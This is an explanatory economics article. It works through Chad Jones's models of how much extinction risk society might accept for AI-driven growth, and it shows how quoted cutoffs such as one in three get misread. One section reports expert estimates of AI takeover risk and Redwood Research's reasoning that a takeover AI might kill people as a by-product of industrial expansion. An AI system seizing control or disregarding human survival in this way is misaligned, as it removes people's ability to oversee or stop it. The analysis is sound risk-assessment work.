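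American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, which provides the one long-run test of γ. If γ were 2 and wages had risen in proportion, an hour's pay would be worth only an eighteenth as much to a worker today as to one working the same hours in 1870. Under log utility it would be worth the same. Americans do work less than they did then, but Chetty counts this decline among the observations that fit a γ below 2. The test therefore favours the lower values, but it can't settle the matter, because Americans now spend their money on things that nobody could buy in 1870.

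The formula also assumes that γ is the same at every level of consumption, and the cutoff depends heavily on this. A planner whose γ is 2 until consumption reaches twice today's level and 1 from then on would make the same choices about ordinary pay rises, savings and insurance as a planner whose γ is always 2. But the cutoff for 10% growth would be 23% instead of 4.9%. Similarly, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) up to twice today's level and a γ of 2 beyond it would look like a log planner in daily life, but the cutoff would be 8.4% instead of 36%. In both cases the cutoff depends mainly on preferences at levels of wealth that almost nobody has experienced.

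### Three jobs for one number

In Jones's model, γ determines three things. The first is how much a person dislikes risk. The second is how reluctant a person is to have more in one year and less in another, and therefore how much a planner cares about growth that mainly benefits richer, later years. The third is how fast a year of life gains value as people get richer, because v rises roughly in proportion to c^(γ−1).

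Attitudes to risk and to time need not match. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin showed in 1989 how to use a separate number for each, and their method is now standard in the study of asset prices. Growiec and Prettner call it the better approach but leave it to future work.

The one-shot gamble is a simple case for the method, because the whole risk resolves on one day. The calculation has two steps:

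1. Use the γ for time to replace each growing future with a constant level of consumption that is equally good. Under log utility, 2% growth is as good as a constant 2.7 times today's consumption, and 10% growth is as good as 148 times. With γ at 2, the figures are 2 times and 6 times.
2. Use the γ for risk to score those constant levels, with the constant term chosen so that a year of life today is still worth 6. Then apply the break-even formula.

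For example, a planner who uses log utility for time and a γ of 2 for risk would give declining AI a score of 7 − 1/2.7, or 6.63, and adopting it and surviving a score of 7 − 1/148, or 6.99. The maximum acceptable extinction risk is then 1 − 6.63/6.99, or 5.2%.

| | Log utility for time | γ = 2 for time |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility for risk | 36% | 14% |
| γ = 2 for risk | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| γ = 4 for risk | 0.3% | 0.6% |

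The planner's attitude to risk affects the maximum acceptable risk of extinction far more than their attitude to time. A planner as patient as people are when they save and as cautious as they are when they invest, which roughly matches the evidence, would accept a risk of a fraction of 1%. In the bottom row, patience even lowers the cutoff, because a patient planner values ordinary growth so highly that AI has little to add.

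The constant term is essential here. The textbook version of Epstein and Zin's preferences omits it and treats a dead person as someone who consumes nothing. When the γ for risk is above 1, that makes any chance of death as bad as certain death, so the cutoff is zero whatever AI offers. People evidently don't judge risk this way, since they accept a small chance of death when they drive to work.

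But a γ of 4 for risk implies that a person who becomes 1% richer values a year of life about 4.2% more, which is implausible because the highest measured figure is 2.6%. The two kinds of evidence cannot both describe people who follow expected utility. Chetty finds a similar conflict between hours of work and financial choices, and concludes that expected utility fails to explain many choices under uncertainty.

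Evidence on the value of life is more relevant to the gamble than evidence from financial markets. A 1% gain in consumption justifies a risk of death of about 1/v per cent. A larger gain is a series of such steps, so the cutoff depends on v at each step. The average response of the value of life to income implies a γ of about 1.3. With that value, the cutoff for 10% growth is 19% if trade-offs over time use log utility and 10% if they use a γ of 2. These cutoffs are extrapolations, because nobody has measured v in people 50 times as rich as today's Americans.

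### Why Growiec and Prettner find cutoffs near zero

Growiec and Prettner get much smaller numbers than any of these at a γ of 1.5 or 2. Their planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% after an AI takes over economic decisions, using discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

Their results fall off a cliff as γ rises above 1. In the log case, with AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the cutoff is 45%. At 1.5 it is 0.28%. This looks like an effect of curvature, but most of it comes from their decision to score life at a subsistence level of consumption no higher than death. That choice makes the implied value of a year of life rise steeply with γ:

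| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The assumption does little harm in the log case, because 11 is at the top of the range that American evidence supports. But each increase in γ above 1 also raises the value of life, by a factor of about 40 between the first two rows and more than 100 between the last two. With a realistic value of life, the cutoff still falls as γ rises, but only from 59% to 8%.

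The same assumption affects their estimate of how far off certain extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it in return for fast growth now. With γ at 1.5, the estimate is 196 years. If a year of life is worth 6, it is about 63 years.

Growiec and Prettner also take low values of γ seriously because, like Jones, they suspect that the company leaders who may make the decision are less cautious than average, and competition may push those leaders to take even more risk. A γ of 1 would then better describe what society will do, but it would not show what society should do. Against this, they cite an argument from evolutionary theory that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately.

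### Does utility have a ceiling?

Jones objects to log utility because it would justify almost any risk for a singularity, and notes that a large economics literature focuses on values of γ above 1. harsimony adds an argument from finance. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that is equivalent to using log utility, produces portfolios that many investors consider too risky, partly because small errors in the estimated odds lead to large bets. If log utility is too risky for investing, it is hard to defend for a decision about human survival.

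However, an unwelcome conclusion is not evidence about how much well-being a person can have. Trammell doubts that anyone has measured the ceiling on well-being. In the talk, he imagines a society, the Golden Horde, where horses are the only thing to consume. Its economists would find that well-being rises with the number of horses, but only towards a limit. Yet an ordinary person in a rich country today seems better off than a member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. The economists would have found only how much horses can do for people.

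Better price statistics would not solve this. If no number of horses is as good as modern life, then no multiple of the Horde's consumption equals ours. Economists usually assume that when official figures miss the benefits of new products, consumption has risen by more than the figures show, but in this case no larger figure would be right either. In a separate essay, Trammell notes that a single measure of real consumption works well only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same preferences. A fifty-fold rise in measured consumption is therefore an uncertain guide to how much better life would be.

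Trammell formalizes this idea with a model in which a person spreads total consumption C evenly among L different products. The utility from each product has a ceiling, as in Jones's formula with γ above 1. Consuming more of the same products brings the person closer to a total ceiling of L/(γ − 1), while adding a new product raises that ceiling. Growth in both C and L can therefore increase well-being without limit, even though extra spending on any fixed set of products soon loses its value. Trammell adds that this applies only to new products that more of the old ones cannot replace. A loaf of bread twice the usual size, for example, would not count as a new product.

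New products offer another explanation of why people seem cautious about risk but relaxed about saving. A person who suddenly became three times richer today would hardly know what to buy. In 30 years there will be more worth buying, so saving still makes sense. Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year, interest rates exceed impatience by 2 percentage points, and γ is really 4. The model fits these figures if the range of products grows by 1.5% a year. An economist who ignored new products would conclude from the same growth and interest rates that γ is 1. The abstract of Trammell's paper on the subject, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), argues that standard models typically understate the benefits of growth for this reason. Trammell does not claim in the talk that new products are the main cause of the equity premium puzzle.

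The maximum acceptable risk depends heavily on the ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's ceiling is 7 and a singularity justifies a risk of up to 7.1%. If AI also brought new products that raised the ceiling by a tenth, to 7.7, total welfare with AI would be 385 and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/385, or 16%. If the ceiling doubled at once, or rose by 1% a year forever, total welfare would be 700 and the cutoff 54%. If it rose by 2% a year or more, total welfare would be infinite and the planner would again accept any risk short of certainty.

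Those figures assume that nobody would invent the new products without AI. If ordinary growth would also raise the ceiling by 1% a year, AI adds only more consumption, and the cutoff falls back to about 7% or less. Trammell's argument therefore strengthens the case for AI only to the extent that AI would bring new kinds of goods that people would otherwise get much later or never. The most valuable of these may also be medical, and the model already counts their benefits as longer lives.

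A different objection is that all the evidence on γ and on the value of life comes from present-day people, mostly Americans. If AI led to conscious software, the beneficiaries might be digital minds that can be copied, run at different speeds or altered to enjoy more. We can't learn from studies of wages how quickly extra resources would lose value for them. harsimony and Houlden both mention digital minds as a way AI could increase the population, and for a planner who adds up everyone's well-being, there is no limit to how much a larger population could add. If a singularity also left ten times as many minds as there would otherwise be people, each with a score of 7, the cutoff with γ at 2 would be 1 − 325/3,500, or 91%.

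How much weight this deserves depends on whose welfare the planner counts. A planner who cares only about people now alive can ignore it. One who counts digital minds equally must also reconsider giving extinction a value of zero, since machines that replaced humanity might have lives of value too. A positive value would raise the cutoff further. Both steps depend on whether software can be conscious, which economic evidence can't establish.

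### Taking the gamble more than once

Jones's planner decides once, but real societies may face a series of such decisions, and harsimony asks what would happen to a society that applied the cutoff each time.

Suppose ordinary growth is zero and each new AI system offers to double consumption. The planner accepts each gamble at exactly the break-even risk, so the chance of surviving it equals utility before the gamble divided by utility after it. With γ at 2, utility goes from 6 to 6.5 and then to 6.75. The chance of surviving both gambles is

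(6/6.5) × (6.5/6.75) = 6/6.75

The 6.5 cancels. However many gambles there are, every number in the middle cancels in the same way, which leaves

**chance of surviving them all = u(start) / u(end)**

With γ at 2, u(end) can never exceed 7, so the planner never accepts a chance of survival below 6/7, or 86%. The acceptable risk is 7.7% for the first doubling of consumption, 3.7% for the second and 1.8% for the third, and it roughly halves with each further doubling. These risks shrink fast enough that the combined risk over any number of doublings stays below 1/7, or about 14%, the same risk the planner would accept for a single jump to infinite consumption. With γ at 1.5, the lowest acceptable chance of survival is 6/8, or 75%.

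Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, so the maximum acceptable risk falls slowly, from 10.4% for the first doubling to 5.4% for the tenth. If the maximum acceptable risk is taken each time, the chance of surviving ten doublings is 6/12.9, or 46%. After 100 doublings it is 8%, and it tends to zero as the gambles continue.

The log planner makes no mistake by the standards of expected utility. A 46% chance of a life that scores 12.9 is worth 6, the same as the life the planner started with. But a planner who always finds the next gamble acceptable will almost certainly end in extinction, in exchange for a shrinking chance of ever greater wealth. The Kelly criterion avoids this problem with money because log utility makes having nothing infinitely bad, so the bettor never stakes everything. Jones's constant term gives death a utility of zero rather than minus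 infinity, so the log planner stakes everything repeatedly.

The 86% floor holds only when the benefit is extra consumption and the ceiling stays fixed. If each new system also raised the ceiling or added more minds, the planner would keep finding large risks acceptable. The value of longer lives is limited only if people discount their own future. At a personal discount rate of 1%, abolishing natural death would double the value of a life, from 50 discounted years to 100, so break-even gambles on longevity alone would leave at least a 50% chance of survival. Without discounting, each doubling of lifespan would justify another gamble with a 50% chance of extinction, so the chance of survival would have no floor.

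## Checking a quoted figure: one in three, 35%, 4.9% and 2%

The best-known number in Jones's work, a one-in-three chance of human extinction, comes from the simpler of the working paper's two models, in which society decides how much AI to use. It is the total risk that society runs after choosing the amount it likes best. People usually quote it as the highest risk that society should accept in return for AI-driven growth, but society would accept a risk of up to 40% for the same reward.

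Jones was already presenting the figure in the Princeton lecture of May 2023, as Markus' Academy recorded in its summary.

### Where one in three comes from

Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. Each year of use makes consumption grow by 10% (g) and adds a 1% risk of extinction (δ). After T years, consumption is e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). In this model δ is the risk for each year of use, whereas in the one-shot gamble it is the whole risk.

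The "years" measure how much AI society uses, not calendar time, because Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If society chooses 40 years of use, it immediately becomes 55 times as rich or dies out.

One more year of use gives everyone 10% more consumption. It also gives everyone a 1% chance of losing their life, and each year of that life is worth v years of consumption, so the expected cost is 1% of v. Another year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. Because v rises as people get richer, the cost eventually catches up with the benefit, and society should stop at the level of consumption c* where

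**v(c\*) = g/δ**

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio, which here is 10%/1%, or 10. A year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption today, so the 1% risk in the first year of use is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, while growth adds 10%. With log utility, the value of a year of life, v, is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4. Consumption is then e^4, or about 55 times today's level, a little more than the present gap between the United States and the poorest countries, which Jones puts at about 50 times. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving 40 years of use is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the total risk is 33%.

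The table shows how society fares with other amounts of use. The expected score is the chance of survival multiplied by the score of a year of life afterwards.

| Years of use | Consumption | Total risk | Score if humanity survives | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 18% | 8 | 6.55 |
| 40 | 55 | 33% | 10 | 6.70 |
| 60 | 403 | 45% | 12 | 6.59 |
| 95 | 13,400 | 61% | 15.5 | 6.0 |

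### The chosen risk and the maximum risk

At a 33% risk of extinction, the gamble still raises society's expected score from 6 to 6.7. The cutoff is the risk at which the gamble brings no net gain. For the same 55-fold prize, the break-even formula gives a cutoff of 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

Similarly, someone who buys 33 apples at a dollar each stops there because the next apple is not worth a dollar to them. They might have been willing to pay more than $33 for the 33 apples.

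The table also covers the case where society must take a large package of AI or none. Society would then be indifferent between no AI and about 95 years of use, which carries a total risk of 61% but would make survivors 13,400 times as rich. So even within this one model with log utility, the "acceptable" risk may be 33%, 40% or 61%, depending on what society can choose.

The 35% in Jones's second model is a true cutoff, because society in that model can only take the whole gamble or refuse it. Jones presents it as confirming the simpler model's result. Both models show that a planner with log utility tolerates very large risks, but 33% and 35% are close only by coincidence, as the two figures depend on their inputs and use different values of γ. With the γ of 1.01 used for the 35%, the first model gives 37 years of use and a total risk of 31%.

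Changing one input at a time under log utility separates the two models:

| Change | Risk chosen in the first model | Cutoff in the one-shot gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 33% | 36% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% for each year of use | 50% | 36% |
| Ordinary growth of 1% | 33% | 41% |
| Discount rate of 1% | 33% | 50% |
| Year of life worth 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Year of life worth 11 | 0% | 25% |

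The one-shot gamble has no yearly risk, so a change to yearly risk, such as halving it, doesn't affect its result. The first model has no ordinary growth, and its discount rate cancels out, so changing either doesn't affect the 33%.

The last two rows matter most for anyone who quotes one in three. Over the range that American evidence supports, the first model's answer runs from accepting a one-in-two risk to not using AI at all. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones again values a life at $10 million, but sets it against consumption of $56,000 a year instead of $40,000. Spread over 40 years, that makes a year of life worth about 4.5 times annual consumption, compared with the 6 behind the 33%. At 4.5, society would use AI for 55 years and accept a total risk of 42%.

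The 33% is also too high because it leaves out ordinary growth. Houlden's extension includes that growth and spreads the risk over the years AI is used. The best period of use is then 15 years, which at a 1% risk of extinction per year gives a total risk of 14%.

### Higher curvature and a higher yearly risk

The same stopping rule gives the rest of Jones's first table. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 after 4.5 years of use, when consumption is 57% higher than today and the total risk is 4.4%. With γ at 3, society stops after 2.4 years, when consumption is 27% higher and the total risk is 2.4%. Jones rounds these risks to 4% and 2%.

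These figures are very close to the one-shot cutoffs of 4.9% and 1.9%, but the gains are quite different. In the first model, society gets a single rise in consumption of 57% or 27%. In the second, it gets growth of 10% a year forever. The highest extinction risk society would accept is 5.7% for the 57% rise and 3.1% for the 27% rise.

The stopping rule also explains why society never switches the AI on at a yearly risk of 2%, whatever γ is. The ratio g/δ falls to 5, while a year of life is already worth 6 times a year's consumption. The first year of use would therefore bring an expected loss of 12% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%. Jones lists this drop in accepted risk, from 33% to zero with log utility, as the first of the paper's five key points.

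The change looks like a cliff partly because Jones shows only two yearly risks. Filling in others gives a steep slope:

| Risk for each year of use | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
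| 1.67% or more | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The point where use stops altogether is g/v, or 10%/6.

Under log utility, a safer AI leads to a higher total risk. If the yearly risk halves, society uses the AI three and a half times as long, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63% (1 − 1/e). A high total in this model can therefore mean that the AI is comparatively safe and that society uses it for a long time. With γ at 2, the total stays below 6% at any yearly risk.

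### What changed between versions

Four versions of the paper are in circulation. The first, Jones's version 0.7, is dated 12 September 2023, and the NBER working paper followed in November. These two versions have the same numbers in all three results tables.

The November version is worded more carefully in places. Society runs the AI for "the equivalent of 40 years" instead of 40 years. In September Jones concluded that, with longer lives and a low discount rate, any risk short of certain disaster might be worth bearing, which became "large existential risks" in November. Jones also changed the example meant to show that population growth does not drive the result. The September example was a world lasting 10,000 years with a million births a year and a constant death rate, while the November example is a world where everyone lives for a fixed number of years. Both give a cutoff of about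 50%.

Jones issued a revised version as a Stanford working paper in April 2024. According to Houlden's post of that month, it discounts a person's own later years separately from later generations. With γ at 2 or 3, the cutoffs for an AI that also halves the death rate are now close to 25%, compared with 26.5% to 29% in 2023 for growth of 10%. The first model and its stopping rule did not change.

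Separate discounting has a larger effect on the cutoffs for growth alone. Suppose births are steady, people discount their own later years at 1% and face a death rate of 1%, and the planner discounts the lives of people born later at 1% a year. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption from the first day would be worth 350 to each person, or 350/0.01 = 35,000 in total. Growth falls short of that total by 25/(0.01 + 0.02) = 833 without AI and 8.3/(0.01 + 0.10) = 76 with it. The cutoff is (833 − 76)/(35,000 − 76), or 2.2%, less than half the 2023 figure of 4.9%. With γ at 3, the cutoff falls from 1.9% to 0.5%.

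The cutoffs fall because this planner gives more weight to people born later, who would be rich even without AI. With log utility, the same change raises the cutoff from 36% to 57%, because the planner always values further growth. These discount rates are only an illustration, and readers can check Jones's own settings in the journal article's replication files.

The Jones article that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in December 2024 has almost the same abstract as the 2023 versions. None of the abstracts contains a number, so a reader cannot tell from them which version a quoted cutoff comes from. harsimony's 30% for doubled lifespans follows the 2023 discounting, while someone who quotes 25% for the same benefit is probably using the 2024 version.

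### Later restatements

Jones has sometimes merged the two models when summarising them. Slides from July and August 2025 pose "the Oppenheimer Question", which is whether to use AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. For log utility, the slide gives a 33% risk, which is the risk chosen in the first model, although the question comes from the second. The second model's answer is 36% with the 2023 discounting, and 50% or more either with separate discounting at the rates above or with later-born people discounted at 2%.

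For γ = 2 or 3, the same slide gives a cutoff of "2% or less". That matches the 2023 table for γ = 3, but the table's cutoff for γ = 2 is 4.9%. However, Jones cites the 2024 article on the slide, and with separate discounting and a social rate of 1% or slightly lower, the cutoff for γ = 2 does fall to about 2%. The slide may well be right about the later version.

In the SIEPR article of May 2024, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". No row of the 2023 table matches these figures. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Jones was speaking informally and had revised the model by then, and the size of the jump is about right in every version. The SIEPR article also describes the one-in-three risk as a chance that AI would end humanity in the next 40 years,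 which treats an amount of AI use as a period of time.

A quoted 2% is especially easy to misread because it can refer to several different quantities. In the first model, it is both the yearly risk at which society refuses AI altogether and the total risk society chooses when γ is 3. It is also the one-shot cutoff when γ is 3, rounded up, and Aaronson's Faust parameter. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, an early discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter explained that the one-shot figure requires AI to do nothing for mortality, growth to rise from 2% to 10%, and extra wealth to lose its value very quickly. The commenter added that larger benefits from AI, or more value placed on enormous wealth, would raise the figure markedly.

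The one-in-three figure returned to the news in June 2026, when Jones was about to join Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Andrea Miotti (2026), head of the campaign group ControlAI, quoted the working paper in a post on X, *Chad Jones, economist who'll be joining Anthropic*. The quoted sentence says that a one-in-three chance of ending human existence is optimal in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards. The quotation is accurate and keeps the words "with log utility", but it leaves out that Jones made up the yearly risk of 1%, that a risk of 2% would mean no AI at all, and that the figure drops to 4% when γ is 2.

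Headlines left out more of the context. PlayGround.ru (2026), a Russian video-game site, reported that an Anthropic economist had called the risk of humanity's disappearance "optimal", and traced the attention to a *Financial Times* article about Jones's research. Ksenia Kovalenko (2026), writing for the Ukrainian magazine *Focus*, ran a headline about an "acceptable" 33% probability of extinction. "Optimal" is Jones's own word for the best amount of AI use under one set of assumptions. "Acceptable" suggests a maximum, which would be 40% in the same model. Readers could take either word as a recommendation, which Jones disclaims in the paper.

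### A checklist for quoted cutoffs

1. Is the risk yearly or total? In the first model, a 1% risk for each year of use becomes 33% after 40 years.
2. Did society choose this risk, or is it the most that society would accept? If society could decide how much AI to use, the figure is a choice, and the maximum for the same reward is higher.
3. What is γ? A risk of a third or more for consumption alone points to log utility or something close to it.
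4. Does the AI also lengthen lives? With γ at 2 or 3, a cutoff of 25% to 30% normally means that it halves the death rate.
5. What is the discount rate, and does it apply to a person's own later years, to people born later, or to both at once? Figures from 2023 use one rate for both.
6. How fast would consumption grow without AI? The first model assumes no growth at all, and the one-shot gamble assumes 2% a year.
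7. How much is a year of life worth? Most of Jones's figures use 6 years of consumption, and a lower value raises the risk that society accepts.

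## Comparing the cutoff with estimates of the actual risk

To decide whether to adopt AI, the planner must compare the cutoff, whether 4.9% or 36%, with the probability of extinction that adoption adds to the danger humanity would face anyway. If the chance of extinction is 2% without AI and 10% with it, the planner compares 0.98 × U0 with 0.90 × U1. The added risk to compare with the cutoff is therefore 1 − 0.90/0.98, or 8.2%.

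Published estimates, often called p(doom) for "probability of doom", seldom measure the risk that the cutoff applies to. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. An estimate may also cover only the years up to a certain date, or not specify what would happen without AI.

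### Surveys and forecasts

In the most quoted survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected predictions in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each researcher answered at most one of three versions of the extinction question, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

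| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so the figure in the last row should not be higher than the one in the first. It was also higher in 2022, which suggests that the wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. They also caution that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no special skill at forecasting. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part.

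Grace ran another survey in the same series in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as coming soon in October 2025. A different group asked the audience of a public event at Harvard an adapted version of the first question, and the average answer before the event was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the figure is weak evidence about the actual risk.

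The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that comes closer to what the planner needs, because it compares two futures. A panel of AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Growth of 10% a year belongs to the second future, so the added risk is about 8 percentage points.

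Much of that risk lies decades away, so a planner who discounts the future gives it less weight. In the rapid case, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. This calculation assumes that every such catastrophe is an extinction and that each portion of the risk falls in the middle of its period. At a discount rate of 2%, the 10% then weighs as much as a 6% risk taken today, and the slow future's 2% weighs about as much as a 1% risk. The difference is a little under 5%, almost the same as the cutoff for γ = 2. The extinction risk on these forecasts must be lower, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive.

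Forecasts of extinction itself are lower. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly extinct by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The AI risk is below the 4.9% cutoff for γ = 2 but above the 1.9% cutoff for γ = 3.

Some of the people who build AI give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Hinton told CNN that such probabilities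 are wild guesses, Axios reports. They range from the view of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%.

### Takeover and extinction

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk that AI systems take over or disempower humanity within the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

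In a Toronto lecture the week before, Christiano had defined a takeover as AI systems running the world with nobody able to stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). His definition doesn't require that many people die, though he thinks that reasonably likely.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates that a takeover would cause human extinction about 25% of the time and kill about half of all living people on average. An AI with complete power and no interest in people would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources such an AI could eventually reach, so even a very slight concern for people might lead it to spare them. One reader replied that the chance of the AI caring even that much was at most 10% to 15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

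On Redwood's guess, a 10% risk of takeover means a 2.5% risk of extinction. Comparing only the 2.5% with the cutoff would wrongly count every other takeover as a success. With γ at 2, society without AI has 325 units of welfare. If a takeover kills half of humanity on average and the survivors live as well as they would have without AI, it leaves 162.5 units. A successful AI is worth 341.7 units, which is 16.7 more than no AI and 179.2 more than a takeover. The highest acceptable risk of takeover is therefore 16.7/179.2, or 9.3%. Christiano's estimate for a single year is already about that high, and survivors without any power might live much worse than this assumes, which would lower the cutoff.

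### Why the average matters and the median doesn't

A planner who is unsure of the risk should use the mean of the possible values. Each extra percentage point of extinction risk costs the same amount of expected welfare, 3.4 units with γ at 2, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 31%. High and low possibilities therefore offset each other exactly in proportion to their probabilities:

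expected welfare from adopting = (1 − mean of δ) × U1

Suppose the planner thinks there is a 70% chance that the extinction risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 30%. The mean risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30%, or 9.7%, well above the 4.9% cutoff. Adopting AI would be worth 0.903 × 341.7, or 308.5, against 325 for declining, so the planner should decline. Comparing the cutoff with the median risk, which is only 1%, would wrongly suggest adopting.

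The median and mean differ widely in the 2023 survey, at 5% and 16.2%. With γ at 1.5 and AI growth of 10%, the cutoff is 10%, which is above the median but below the mean. With log utility, the cutoff is 36%, which is above both. A median is especially misleading when opinion divides into camps. Growiec and Prettner cite Field (2025), who finds two camps among AI experts, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they cannot.

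Taking the mean of a survey assumes that every respondent is equally likely to be right. A few answers of 90% or more raise the mean a lot, and a planner with good reason to distrust those respondents could give them less weight. But dropping them only because their answers are extreme would ignore the possibility that matters most to the decision.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer if the size of the gain depends on the same facts as the risk. Suppose there is an even chance that AI proves powerful, bringing 10% growth and an 8% extinction risk, or disappoints, bringing neither. The mean risk is 4%, below the cutoff of 4.9%. But expected utility is 319.7 with adoption and 325 without it, so the planner should still refuse. All the gain comes in the future with the 8% risk, so 8% is the figure to compare with the cutoff. Jones expects danger and growth to arrive together, which makes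 the experts' 10% risk estimate for rapid progress more relevant than an average over all possible futures.

### When waiting beats both options

If the risk is below the cutoff, adopting AI now is better than never adopting it, but waiting may be better than both. With γ at 2 and a risk of 4%, adopting now is worth 328 and never adopting is worth 325. If five years of safety research would cut the risk to 2%, waiting for it before adopting is worth 332.4, which more than doubles the gain over never adopting.

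| Risk falls from 4% to 2% | γ = 2 | Log utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adopting now, at 4% | 3 | 178 |
| Gain from adopting after five years, at 2% | 7.4 | 171 |
| Longest wait worth making | 19 years | 3 years |

A planner with log utility is in more of a hurry because each year without rapid growth means losing so much welfare. Someone who thinks the benefit of extra wealth shrinks quickly as people get richer should therefore be more patient as well as more cautious.

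Waiting also helps even if it only reveals how large the risk is. A planner who gives a 70% chance to a risk of 1% and a 30% chance to a risk of 30% would do better to decline AI forever, which is worth 325, than to adopt it now, which is worth 308.5. But if ten years of research would show which risk is the true one, the planner could wait and adopt AI only if the risk is 1%. That plan is worth about 331. The spread of possible risks therefore matters when the planner can learn, although it doesn't affect a one-time decision.

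*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this problem for a technology that society can scale up but never scale back. People learn about its dangers both by using it more and by waiting, since some side effects take years to appear. More use speeds up learning but may commit society to something harmful, while waiting postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a regulator who doesn't know what a developer knows or wants does best with a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can scale at each date. The regulator raises the cap if the evidence is reassuring and holds it if the evidence is bad. They assume that the regulator can enforce the cap on everyone, which is the main difficulty in practice.

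In the simpler of Jones's models, the case for a pause looks somewhat stronger than it did. Houlden reported in August 2025 that the code behind the original results on optimal pauses contained an error, and that with the corrected code a pause is optimal for some input values.

Waiting may not be possible. Christiano argues that if a laboratory slows down for safety, an adversary may steal its models or methods and race ahead. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly six to 12. If he is right, society has to prepare in advance to be able to wait.

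### Paying to make AI safer

Spending may also reduce the risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that society will build AI and asks how much to spend on making it safe. If a life is valued at $10 million, an average American should pay at most $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. Within that limit, the budget depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

In Jones's main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year.

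Spending to reduce the risk is worthwhile only if a simple calculation gives a result above 1. A decade from now, an average American's remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting. If the risk is 1% and half of it is avoidable, removing that half is worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 years of consumption. Multiplying this by the ten years available, and by one half because spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, gives 3. If the risk were 0.1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

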